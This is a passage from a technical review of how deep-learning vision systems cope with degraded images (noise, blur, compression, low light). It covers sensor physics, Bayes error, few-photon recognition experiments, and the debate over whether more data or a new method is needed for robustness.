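# Robustness of deep-learning vision to degraded images: engineering fixes and conceptual limits

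## What degraded images are and what is in dispute

Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images: the name of an object in a photograph, say, or the position of a pedestrian in front of a car. Since 2012 the field has relied mainly on deep learning, which means training neural networks of many layers on large collections of examples. In that year a network named AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues, won the field's main contest in object recognition with an error rate of 16.4%, against 25.8% for the previous year's winner. (An answer counted as wrong only if the correct label was missing from the program's five best guesses.)

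Most photographs in such contests are clear, but images in practical use are often degraded. Degradation is any loss of image quality, such as from low light, noise, blur, compression or fog. A network that names objects correctly in clear photographs may fail on the same objects in degraded ones. People cope better. *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks* notes that they can still recognise objects when driving through snow, rain, fog or dim light. Researchers call a vision system robust if its accuracy falls little on degraded input. They disagree on whether more data, better training, image repair and better sensors will make deep-learning systems robust, or whether a different kind of method is needed.

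### From the scene to the network

A computer represents a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). The network receives only these numbers, so a degradation can affect it only by changing them.

Fog, rain and darkness degrade an image before light reaches the camera. Fog scatters light and reduces contrast, and in the dark there is little light to collect.

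The lens focuses light onto the sensor. Anything outside the range of focus is blurred, and even a perfect lens spreads each point of light into a small spot because of diffraction. Goesele, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses*, give the smallest angle a lens can resolve as about 1.22 λ/D, where λ is the wavelength of the light and D is the diameter of the opening. For light of 500 nanometres and an opening of one millimetre, this is about 2.1 arc minutes (an arc minute is a sixtieth of a degree), twice as coarse as the centre of human vision. Focus error and pixel size also set limits, and the coarsest limit determines the resolution. Real lenses also have aberrations such as coma, whose blur differs in shape from the uniform disc that older tests use to represent defocus. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) therefore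 tests these aberrations separately.

On the sensor, each pixel holds a photodiode, which turns photons into electrons, and further circuits amplify the signal and convert it into a number. Noise enters here. Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues (2026), in *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind*, write the recorded image as a sum:

recorded image = clean signal + shot noise + read noise + banding noise + quantisation noise

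Shot noise comes from the light itself. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects *n* of them on average varies by about √*n* from one exposure to the next, which is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. Read noise comes from the electronics, banding from uneven readout of the rows, and quantisation noise from rounding to whole levels. These do not shrink as the light dims, so they also become larger relative to the signal. Dim light therefore lowers the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the useful signal relative to random variation.

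*Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (Chugunov, 2025) describes three ways a camera can brighten a dark picture, each with a drawback. A wider aperture lets in more light but blurs the background. A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. Higher gain (the ISO setting) amplifies signal and noise equally, so the picture gets brighter but the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. *Multi-exposure HDR Imaging* (2026) describes the same trade-off for cameras on vehicles and robots, which must choose between a clean but blurred image and a sharp but noisy one. Software for very dark scenes may amplify the raw values 100 to 200 times. Mohammadi and colleagues show that at such gains, a tiny error in the level the camera treats as black becomes a visible colour cast.

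A dedicated chip, the image signal processor, then turns the raw readings into a picture. Each photodiode sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so the processor has to estimate the two missing colours at each pixel from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) describes the usual next steps as denoising, colour correction and tone mapping, which compresses a scene's wide range of brightness to fit a screen. Engineers designed these steps for human viewers. According to *FreqAdapt* (2026), errors can accumulate from step to step, and the process can lose information that recognition needs.

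A JPEG encoder discards detail by dividing the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels, describing each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounding the strength of each pattern, usually the fine ones most. Under strong compression, the block edges become visible and ripples appear beside sharp outlines. This rounding can significantly lower a network's accuracy, according to *JPEG Compliant Compression for Both Human and Machine, A Report* (2025). The drop depends on both the file size and which detail the encoder keeps. *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision* (2026) shows pictures that a small network misclassified after standard JPEG compression but classified correctly after an encoder tuned for networks compressed them to the same size. The pictures were chosen as illustrations, but the tuned encoder's advantage held across three datasets.

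Finally, the recognition software lowers the resolution. In *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, the test procedure shrinks each image to 256×256 pixels and keeps the central 224×224, a common size for image classifiers. That leaves about 50,000 pixels, compared with the 48 million that the main camera of an iPhone 14 Pro records.

It matters where in this chain a degradation arises. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out that poor focus, motion and smoothing by the processor all look like blur, but vary differently across the frame and worsen for different reasons. A detector that withstands one may still fail under another. Researchers mostly study corruptions, which are degradations that software adds to clean images at several strengths, called severities. At severity 3 on a widely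 used scale, Becker and colleagues measured a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of closeness to the original, where higher is closer) of 15.8 decibels for Gaussian noise and 26.7 for JPEG compression. The noise therefore produced roughly twelve times the squared error of the compression at the same severity.

### How networks learn to recognise images

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. To train one on labelled images, engineers feed it an image, compare its output with the correct label, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this many times over the whole collection. For the 2012 contest, ImageNet supplied 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.

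AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Early layers respond to edges and texture, and later layers combine these responses over larger areas. A vision transformer, a newer design, cuts the image into patches and computes at each layer how much each patch should draw on every other, so even the first layer can relate distant parts of the image. Vision-language models take images and text together and answer in text, so a user can ask what a road sign says without supplying a fixed list of labels. *Robust-R1* (2025) trains a vision-language model to reason about the degradation in an image before answering.

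Developers measure a network's accuracy on test images not used in training. A good score shows that the network has learned more than the individual training images, but the score holds only for similar images. Using a network trained on daylight photographs in a night-time security camera creates a distribution shift, a difference between the training images and those the network processes in use. Images of a kind absent, or nearly absent, from the training data are called out-of-distribution.

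Deliberate attacks are a separate problem and not the subject here. An attacker calculates a change to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice, that pushes a particular network towards a wrong answer, whereas fog and sensor noise are not designed to cause errors. The two problems may also respond differently to more training data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images and finds that resistance to attack grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

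### Three possible causes of failure

Suppose that a system cannot read a car's number plate in a photograph taken at night.

A degraded image may not contain enough information to identify what it shows. If a license plate covers only four pixels by two, many different plates would have produced the same pixel values, and no program could tell them apart. The lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on given inputs is called the Bayes error, and more training cannot reduce it. The remedy is either a better measurement, with more light, a larger lens or a second sensor, or a system that declines to answer.

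However, a person may be able to read the plate through the grain when the network cannot, because the network was trained on clean daylight pictures without grain of that sort. Engineers can train the network on night-time images, restore the picture until it resembles the training pictures, or adapt the network to the images it now receives.

The network may also be performing the wrong kind of computation, relying on fine local detail that noise destroys rather than on the outlines of the characters, which survive. *What Do Visual Neural Networks Learn?* (2025) reviews experiments that suggest this. Changing a few pixels, the background or the lighting often fools networks but hardly affects people. Networks can also give the same answer after the patches of an image are shuffled, which disrupts human recognition. The review concludes that networks have learned fairly low-level cues that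 work extremely well on internet images but poorly on many others that people find easy. If so, more images of the same sort will not fix the problem, and the remedy is a system that computes something else, such as a description of an object's shape.

Mismatch and faulty computation are hard to tell apart in practice, because the training data shape the computation. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) hypothesize that networks rely too heavily on fine detail because their training sets contain no blurry pictures. If they are right, the faulty computation results from the mismatch, and better data would fix both. Much of the dispute is about how much of the networks' trouble with degraded images this explains.

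### The two positions

On one view, the failures reflect the images networks have been trained on, and they will shrink as training improves. Jang, in *Ecological Vision Hypothesis*, argues that people learn their robustness from constant encounters with blur, noise and partly hidden objects, and that networks given similar challenges should become more robust too. Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026), in *Better Models Through Worse Images*, report that training on degraded pictures brings convolutional networks closer to people. Much of the support for this view comes from an older comparison of many models with human observers on distorted images, which Geirhos (2022) describes in *Do machines see like humans?*. The amount of training data mattered more than the type of model, and standard models trained on extremely large datasets matched or surpassed people on distortions absent from their training.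 None of the successful models imitated the brain closely, and Geirhos compares attempts to do so with building aeroplanes that have feathers.

The opposing view is that scale has improved scores without correcting what networks compute. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2026) write that a striking mismatch with human vision persists despite years of research and dramatic scaling, with networks still relying more on texture than on shape and lacking robustness to distortion. In about 2019, John Tsotsos, a computer scientist at York University, argued in Nautilus' *Computers and Humans 'See' Differently. Does It Matter?* that classification is the easy part of vision, because a program can master it by finding correlations in masses of data. He predicted that "the wall is coming" as harder tasks expose the limits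 of the approach. Most of today's large models came later, so their results can test his prediction.

The disagreement needs definitions, because almost any improvement can otherwise be called either a breakthrough or routine work. Incremental engineering means adding data, computing power, data augmentation (training on altered copies of images), processing or sensors while leaving the method of learning and inference essentially unchanged. In a clear example, Jang and Tong made an ordinary convolutional network more robust by adding blurry images to the clear ones in its training set.

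A conceptual advance changes what a system computes or how it learns, beyond adding resources or parts to current methods. Most image classifiers are feed-forward, meaning that the image passes through the layers once to produce an answer. A system with feedback would be a conceptual advance because it would test its first interpretation against the image and revise it. People similarly look again when they reach a jarring conclusion, and the model of the visual cortex that Nautilus describes refines its picture of the world through repeated loops. Infant-like training, in which Lu and colleagues vary the quality of the training images to follow the development of a child's sight, is harder to classify because it could be described as scheduled augmentation or as a new way of learning.

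The engineering view would gain support if accuracy on degraded images kept rising as training data grew, even for degradations absent from training, and if the remaining errors fell mostly on images that people cannot make out either. The result Geirhos describes is of this kind, but very large collections of web images are bound to include dark, blurred and heavily compressed ones, so it is hard to establish that a distortion was new to the network.

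The case for a conceptual advance would be stronger if improvements did not extend beyond the degradations used in training, or if people still outperformed networks on identical images however much data the networks received. The size of the gap depends partly on the test. Shen et al. (2025), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, tested a continuous range of corruption and found a larger gap between networks and people than earlier benchmarks had revealed. A large gap does not identify its cause, because mismatched training data and a faulty computation would each produce one. Experiments that change only the computation or only the training images are better at separating these causes.

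## How much information a degraded image still carries

A person and a network given the same photograph start from the same pixel values, so missing information limits them both. Noise, blur and compression each remove different information.

### What noise, blur and compression remove

When a pixel collects *n* photons on average, the count varies by about √*n*, because photon counts follow the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The pixel's signal-to-noise ratio is therefore *n*/√*n* = √*n*. In *Seeing into Darkness*, Chen and Perona (2016) express this ratio in bits, the number of binary digits of brightness that a pixel carries reliably. Eight bits correspond to a ratio of 256, which takes about 65,000 photons, and every further bit takes four times as much light. They calculate that an eighth-of-a-second exposure yields about 7.5 bits in an office lit at 250 lux, but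 3.5 bits under a full moon, at 1 lux.

Read noise of *r* electrons lowers the ratio further, to *n*/√(*n* + *r*²). Gnanasambandam and Chan (2020), in *Image Classification in the Dark using Quanta Image Sensors*, assume a read noise of 2 electrons for a conventional sensor and 0.25 for a quanta image sensor, which can count individual photons. At 100 photons per pixel, their ratios are 9.8 and 10 respectively, but at one photon per pixel they are 0.45 and 0.97.

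Blur spreads each point of light in a fixed pattern, an operation called convolution. *Dirty Pixels* (Diamond, Sitzmann and colleagues, 2017) models a camera in which blur comes first, then photon noise and read noise, and then the sensor clips values that are too bright or too dark. The order matters because the noise is added after the lens has already weakened the fine detail.

To see how much it weakens them, treat the picture as a sum of wave patterns, each with a spatial frequency *f* in cycles per pixel. Blur multiplies the amplitude of each pattern by a transfer factor. For a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels, the factor is

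exp(−2π²σ²*f*²)

With a blur of 2 pixels, stripes that repeat every 20 pixels (*f* = 0.05) keep 82% of their amplitude, while stripes that repeat every 4 pixels (*f* = 0.25) keep about 0.7%. Without noise or rounding, software could restore the fine stripes by multiplying their amplitude by 139. In a real image, this would also amplify the noise 139 times. Rounding can also erase the fine stripes completely. If they originally varied by 50 grey levels above and below a mid-grey of 128, they would vary by only 0.36 of a level after the blur, and an 8-bit file would record 128 at every pixel.

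JPEG encoders commonly discard some detail by storing colour at a lower resolution than brightness, and they discard more by rounding. The encoder represents each block of the image as a mix of 64 wave patterns, divides the strength of each pattern by a step size, and keeps the nearest whole number. If the step is 40, a strength of 65 becomes 2, which the decoder turns back into 80, and any strength between −20 and 20 becomes zero. Faint texture usually disappears first because its strengths are small. Blocks whose 64 strengths round to the same whole numbers produce the same data, so no decoder can determine which of them the camera recorded. Compressing the original picture several times at the same setting and averaging the results does not recover the lost detail, because the rounding errors are the same each time.

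### Bayes error and the effect of processing

A recogniser needs only the right label, so it can succeed on an image that nobody could restore. The limit on recognition is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate possible. It arises, as *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) explains, because the classes overlap. Suppose that 70% of the scenes that would produce a certain blurred image contain a 3 and the other 30% contain an 8. The best answer is "3", and it will be wrong 30% of the time. Averaged over all images *x*, this gives

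Bayes error = 1 − average of the largest *p*(*y* | *x*)

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of label *y* given the image. The value depends on the question as well as on the image quality. A blur that leaves dogs easy to tell from lorries may remove the difference between two breeds of dog.

Processing the image cannot lower this error. The reason is the data processing inequality, which Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, apply to classification. Let *y* be the true label, *x* the recorded image, and *z* anything that software computes from *x* alone, such as a denoised version. The mutual information *I*(*x*,*y*) measures how much knowing *x* reduces the uncertainty about *y*. Since the software has no access to the scene except through *x*,

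*I*(*x*,*y*) ≥ *I*(*z*,*y*)

Turgeman and Tirer also prove that, for two classes, the best possible classifier working on *z* makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier working on *x*. The same holds at each step from the lens to the resized image. A program that sharpens a blurred number plate adds detail learned from other plates, so the result may be a plausible but wrong number. Processing can still help real classifiers, which are not the best possible ones, by making the surviving information easier to use.

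### A worked example with two classes

Turgeman and Tirer analyse a model simple enough for the lowest error to have a formula. There are two equally common classes. Images of one class scatter around an average image −μ and images of the other around +μ, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ at every pixel. The best classifier chooses the nearer average. It makes a mistake only if the noise pushes an image past the midpoint between the two, a distance ‖μ‖ away, where ‖μ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values of μ. With

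*S* = ‖μ‖²/σ²

the lowest possible error is Q(√*S*), where Q(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *t*.

If *S* = 4, the lowest error is Q(2), or 2.3%. Reducing the light to a quarter shrinks the difference between the classes to a quarter but photon noise only by half, so *S* falls to 1 and the lowest error rises to 15.9%. Averaging four such frames halves the noise again, which restores *S* = 4 and an error of 2.3%, because the four frames together collect as many photons as one frame at full light.

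Averaging is less effective when read noise dominates. Read noise does not shrink with the light, so cutting the light to a quarter reduces *S* from 4 to 0.25 and raises the lowest error to 30.9%. Averaging four of these frames raises *S* only to 1, and reaching 4 takes sixteen. Sensors with very low read noise are attractive mainly because they can divide an exposure into many short frames with little loss of information.

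The formula also shows why a very noisy image may still be recognisable. Because ‖μ‖² adds up over all the pixels, many faint differences can add up to a large one. In an image of 10,000 pixels where μ is 2% of the noise at each pixel, a guess based on one pixel would be right 50.8% of the time. Together the pixels give *S* = 10,000 × 0.02² = 4, and the best classifier is right 97.7% of the time, although a person might see only grain.

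That classifier is given both average images exactly, whereas a real one has to estimate them from examples. Turgeman and Tirer also derive an approximate error for this case. For 10,000 pixels and *S* = 4, their formula gives about 29% after training on 100 noisy images per class, 9% after 1,000 and 3% after 10,000. The test images carry the same information in all three cases, so a high error rate on noisy images is weak evidence that information is missing, even when the training images have exactly the same noise as the test images.

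### Recognition from very few photons

Chen and Perona tested how little light recognition needs by simulating dark versions of two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes, 32×32 pixels). Their network collects photons until the odds in favour of one class pass a threshold, so it classifies easy images sooner. This often cut the median number of photons to a third of that needed with a fixed exposure. On MNIST, the network needed less than one photon per pixel to stay within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy in good light. On CIFAR-10, it needed about 20 per pixel to stay within one point, though its error there was about 18% even in good light.

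Chen and Perona also tried a network trained on bright images, after rescaling the dark images to suit it. This network worked well at 220 photons per pixel or more and poorly at lower levels. The two networks received equally informative images, so the difference in their performance cannot be due to missing light.

Gnanasambandam and Chan tested a harder task, telling apart ten breeds of dog, where guessing would give 10% accuracy. In simulation, their classifier reached 72.9% with a quanta image sensor and 69.8% with a conventional one at four photons per pixel. At one photon per pixel, it reached 62.7% with the quanta sensor. The quanta sensor's lead grew from 3.1 points at four photons per pixel to 23.1 at a quarter of a photon, as one would expect from its lower read noise. They confirmed the advantage with real sensors, but on only 30 pictures at each light level.

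Goyal and Gupta (2021), in *Photon-Starved Scene Inference using Single Photon Cameras*, studied bird species classification with single-photon avalanche diodes (SPADs), pixels that report only whether at least one photon arrived during a very short exposure. They trained a network to produce similar representations of the same picture at several light levels. For comparison, they also trained an older design that trains a denoiser and a classifier together.

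| Images | Photons per pixel | Denoiser and classifier | Goyal and Gupta's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 200 species | 0.11 | 27.2% | 42.4% |
| Simulated, 200 species | 1.07 | 44.2% | 58.7% |
| Real camera, 122 species | 0.13 | 13.3% | 21.8% |
| Real camera, 122 species | 1.02 | 21.1% | 35.8% |
| Real camera, 122 species | 2.03 | 24.9% | 39.1% |

At 0.11 photons per pixel, about 90% of pixels record no photons, yet the network identified the right species out of 200 more than 40% of the time. The real camera did worse, partly because its resolution was lower and it recorded no colour. Better training raised accuracy by 15 percentage points at the lowest simulated light level, so at least that many of the older system's errors were not caused by a shortage of photons.

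A dark image may contain enough information to answer some questions about a scene but not others. In *One Photon, Many Worlds*, Lee, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied this by using a generative model to produce images that could have led to a given SPAD measurement. If those images show different digits, the measurement is not enough to identify the digit. In most of their simulations, the brightest pixel received an average of 0.01 photons per frame. The position of a straight edge became stable after about 20 frames, but its orientation took about 100. For handwritten digits, a classifier applied to the generated images exceeded 99% accuracy by 250 frames, or an average of at most 2.5 photons per pixel.

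The same study illustrates the data processing inequality. A standard QR-code reader needed about 5,000 raw frames to work reliably, but only about 100 once the generative model had restored the image. The model could not add information about the particular code, so the 100 frames must already have contained enough to identify it, given knowledge of what QR codes look like. The standard reader could not use that information without the restoration. Lee and colleagues caution that their figures depend on the training data. A model trained only on faces, for example, will produce a face from almost any measurement.

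All these ways of adding up frames assume the scene stays still. When something moves, a long sum blurs it and a short sum leaves it noisy. Sundar, Thodima and colleagues (2026), in *Quanta Perception as Probabilistic Events*, estimate how long ago each pixel's brightness last changed and add up its photons over roughly that period. The sum can then cover 10,000 frames or more for static background but only a few for a moving leg. From the resulting images, a standard vision model could, without retraining, find the pose of a person running through a hall at about 0.05 lux, a twentieth of the light of a full moon. Simply adding up frames did not produce usable images in scenes this dark.

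When the light is too weak for these methods, the remaining option is to change what is measured. In *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference*, Ma, Laydevant and colleagues (2026) calculated how much information frames from an ideal camera carry about the labels of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The information fell rapidly once a frame contained fewer than about 10,000 to 100,000 photons, or roughly 13 to 130 per pixel. This is more than handwritten digits need, probably because a shirt and a pullover differ only in detail. The researchers then replaced the camera with a system that projected a series of learned light patterns onto the object and recorded, for each pattern, only whether a detector registered any light. The system correctly identified 73% of the items with an average of 4.9 detected photons in total, and 82% with 17.

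Two other experiments also change the measurement. In *Ultra-low-light computer vision using trained photon correlations*, Sohoni, Laydevant and colleagues (2026) lit objects with pairs of photons whose positions are linked. This helps separate signal from noise, and it raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points over ordinary light. *Quantum Compressed Sensing Enables Image Classification with a Single Photon* (2026) describes a system that sorts eight digits, with noticeable confusion when it uses one photon and almost none when it uses four. These results do not carry over to a phone or a security camera, which usually has little control over the lighting and has to work with the picture it took.

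### How far ordinary failures are from the limit

Most degraded photographs contain much more light than the images in these experiments. Chen and Perona give 3.5 bits for an exposure of an eighth of a second under a full moon. This corresponds to about 130 photons per pixel, six times what their network needed on CIFAR-10.

The artificial noise in common tests is also far from the limit. Becker and colleagues measured Gaussian noise of severity 3 at 15.8 decibels, which is a typical error of about 41 grey levels out of 255. Suppose a classifier has to choose between two known pictures that differ by 10 levels at each of 10,000 pixels. Half the distance between them is 500 levels, so √*S* is about 12 and the lowest possible error rate is practically zero. Heavy noise can therefore leave most of the useful signal in place, although this example does not estimate the Bayes error for cats, because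 photographs of cats vary far more than two fixed pictures do.

Ordinary networks lose much more accuracy than this would suggest. Diamond and colleagues tested Inception-v4, a network trained on clean ImageNet photographs, on images with the simulated noise and blur of a phone camera. Its accuracy was 80.2% on the original images and 45.5% with the noise simulated for 3 lux. Adding the blur found near the edge of the lens reduced it to 19.7%, but adding the much slighter blur at the centre raised it to 47.4%. Blur adds no information about the scene, so the network must not have used all the information in the sharper images. Networks also improve on the unusual distortions in the LAION-C test set after training on them, which they could not do if the distortions had removed the signal.

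Some everyday images lose too much information for the missing detail to be recovered. A distant face may cover only a few pixels, a moving license plate may blur until its characters merge, and a bright sky may exceed the sensor's range, so that every pixel in it has the same maximum value.

Between these extremes, the Bayes error of degraded photographs would be useful to know but is very hard to measure. *Benchmarks for Image Classification and Other High-dimensional Pattern Recognition Problems* (2018) explains that one would have to know how probable every possible image is within each class and then add up the overlaps along complicated boundaries. Even a CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and no collection of photographs comes close to covering the possible combinations. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) avoids the problem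 by generating artificial versions of standard datasets whose Bayes error is known. Some networks came very close to the optimum on these, but the result applies to real photographs only as far as the artificial ones resemble them.

Another approach uses the uncertainty of human labellers to estimate the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve. For a choice between two classes, the method in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) needs only the probability of each label for each image. It averages the smaller of the two probabilities across all images, so a picture that nine people out of ten call a dog enters the average as 10%. The estimate's accuracy depends on these probabilities. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025), labels with too much uncertainty led to a severe overestimate.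 On Fashion-MNIST, one method of correcting the labels still gave an estimate well above the error of a trained network, which is impossible for a true minimum.

The labels may also have been assigned before the images were degraded. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) points out that people checked the CIFAR-10 photographs before they were shrunk to 32×32 pixels. A label may therefore depend on detail that the small picture no longer contains. Labelling the degraded images instead would remove this mismatch, but the labellers' uncertainty would then reflect what people can make out, and a network trained on such images might make out more.

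The most dependable evidence comes from the performance of classifiers. Apart from sampling error, the Bayes error, which is the lowest error possible, cannot be higher than the lowest error any system has achieved on the same kind of images. Each improvement therefore proves that some earlier failures were avoidable, but the information may be present even when every existing system fails.

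## Why networks trained on clean images fail on degraded ones

Ordinary degradations often leave enough information to recognise an object, so many failures must arise inside the network. In a typical case, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (*AgroVisNet*, 2026) trained a small convolutional network to sort photographs of radish, potato and pointed gourd into 12 classes of healthy and diseased plants. They took the photographs with two ordinary phones under controlled lighting, discarded any with motion blur or severe defocus, and evened out the brightness between sessions. The network classified 99.57% of clean test images correctly. They then degraded the test images at five severities without retraining the network.

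| Degradation | Average accuracy over five severities | Accuracy at the highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 91.9% | 67.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 90.4% | 64.1% |
| Darkening | 65.9% | 23.2% |
| Noise | 63.4% | 20.2% |
| Brightening | 56.4% | 23.9% |

Accuracy stayed above 95% under compression and above 90% under blur until the highest severity. Under noise, it fell from 97.1% at severity 2 to 67.3% at severity 3. Guessing would give about 8%.

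Mandal and colleagues attribute the difference to the training images, which were JPEG files. The network had therefore been trained on compressed images, but not on images with strong noise or large changes in exposure. The training set had no blurred photographs either, but the researchers think the network tolerated mild blur because the texture of the diseased spots remained intact. They did not retrain the network on noisy or brightened images, which would have tested whether the training images explain the difference.

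Accuracy on the clean test set did not reveal these failures. During training, the software randomly rotated, zoomed and shifted the photographs and varied their contrast slightly. In a separate comparison, a network trained without these changes scored 99.20% on clean images and one trained with them scored 99.04%, a difference of three images.

### Cues that do not survive degradation

Training can make a network depend on any pattern that predicts the label. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) give the example of an altered MNIST in which the position of a single pixel reveals the digit. A network can learn to rely on that pixel and will then fail when it is missing.

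Photographs contain many such cues, though less obvious ones. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet photographs. Accuracy exceeded 30% on images reduced to blobs of colour and reached about 50% on images reduced to fine patterns that people can hardly see. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. Even a network that can use only patches of 9×9 pixels, with no information about how they fit together, includes the right label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network. Noise and blur easily destroy detail on the scale of these patches.

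Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested which cues networks and people follow when the cues disagree. They used software to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each of the 1,280 images for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. The score is the shape bias:

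shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that match neither cue do not count towards shape bias, which was 95.9% for people. The networks, all trained on ImageNet, scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

More recent work disputes what these scores mean. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. This matters because convolutional networks trained on ImageNet identified only 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures in these images when they could choose from all their labels. People also often disagreed about which texture an image contained. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that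 the texture covers the background as well as the object, which favours texture answers from networks. The human participants answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have favoured shape answers.

Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time. They smoothed away texture while keeping edges, or cut the image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, which preserves texture but disrupts shape. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each observer kept. CLIP is an encoder that learned to match images with captions, and ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network.

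| Observer | Texture smoothed | 3×3 pieces shuffled | 6×6 pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 93% | 95% | 65% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95% | 96% | 76% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when images were cut into the smaller pieces and shuffled, whereas a network that used only texture would do well on such images. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape, such as the contours of an object's parts. However, their smoothing did not remove all of the texture. By their own measures, a nearly identical setting left about half of it.

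Lu and colleagues, by contrast, report that networks of all kinds typically have a shape bias of only 20% to 40%. The two findings are compatible, because a network may follow texture when texture and shape conflict and still recognise the object when the texture is gone. Recognising objects without their texture matters more for degraded images. Lu and colleagues also tested pictures in which the parts of a scene together form a larger shape. ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.7% of them, two versions of CLIP in 15% to 17%, GPT-4o in 15.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2%. None of these models dates from 2026, but the results show that training on far more data had not been enough to make models use the overall arrangement of an image.

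Mild blur, which removes fine texture, may do little harm to newer systems. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, blurred 100 images that two compact vision-language models had both handled correctly, and each model then failed on three of them. With so few images, the test shows only that the loss was modest at this blur strength.

The evidence suggests that the cues a network relies on depend mainly on its training. ResNet-50 kept far more of its accuracy on shuffled images after modern training, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81% when Geirhos and colleagues trained it on pictures with misleading textures. The task also matters, as Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite images depended more on texture and networks for medical images more on colour. Training to reduce error on clean images contributes to the problem because it does not favour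 cues that survive degradation over fragile ones that predict the label equally well.

### Sensitivity to coarse and fine patterns

In natural photographs, coarse patterns (low spatial frequencies) are much stronger than fine ones, with power falling roughly as the inverse square of the frequency. Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels therefore have about a twenty-fifth of the power of stripes that repeat every 20 pixels. Gaussian noise adds the same power at every frequency, so it obscures the fine patterns first. Blur also removes mainly fine patterns, while fog and reduced contrast mostly change the coarse ones.

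Yin and colleagues measured how sensitive networks are to each frequency by adding one wave pattern at a time to the test images, always at the same strength, and recording the error rate. A network with ordinary training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training on noisy images made a network much less sensitive to fine patterns but more sensitive to the coarsest ones. The same trade-off appeared on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The last column shows results with a filter that removed the fine patterns from every image before it reached the network.

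| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Fine patterns filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 74% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 79% | 89% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 82% |
| Changed contrast | 82% | 57% | 69% |

Yin and colleagues propose that noise makes fine patterns unreliable, so the network learns to depend on coarse ones, which fog and contrast changes disturb. On ImageNet, training with noise raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 45% to 70% but lowered it under fog from 57% to 47%. The filter supports this explanation because it forced the network to use coarse patterns without adding noise to the training images, and it also lowered accuracy under fog and changed contrast.

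Frequency does not explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise that matched fog's strength at each frequency, and accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. If frequency were the full explanation, the training should have helped. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore fine patterns but not coarse ones, because coarse patterns make up most of the image. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes the failure to the noise's random changes, which destroy the normal statistics of natural images. Real fog obscures a scene without destroying these statistics.

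The trade-off depends on the choice of training images. Yin and colleagues' network reached 95% accuracy under both fog and changed contrast after training on a varied mix of alterations that excluded brightness and contrast changes. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) reports that adding wave patterns to such a mix greatly reduced sensitivity at all frequencies. These results favour better training data over a new method, although Yin and colleagues expected that networks would also need designs or training objectives that help them extrapolate to new conditions.

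### Stored averages that no longer fit

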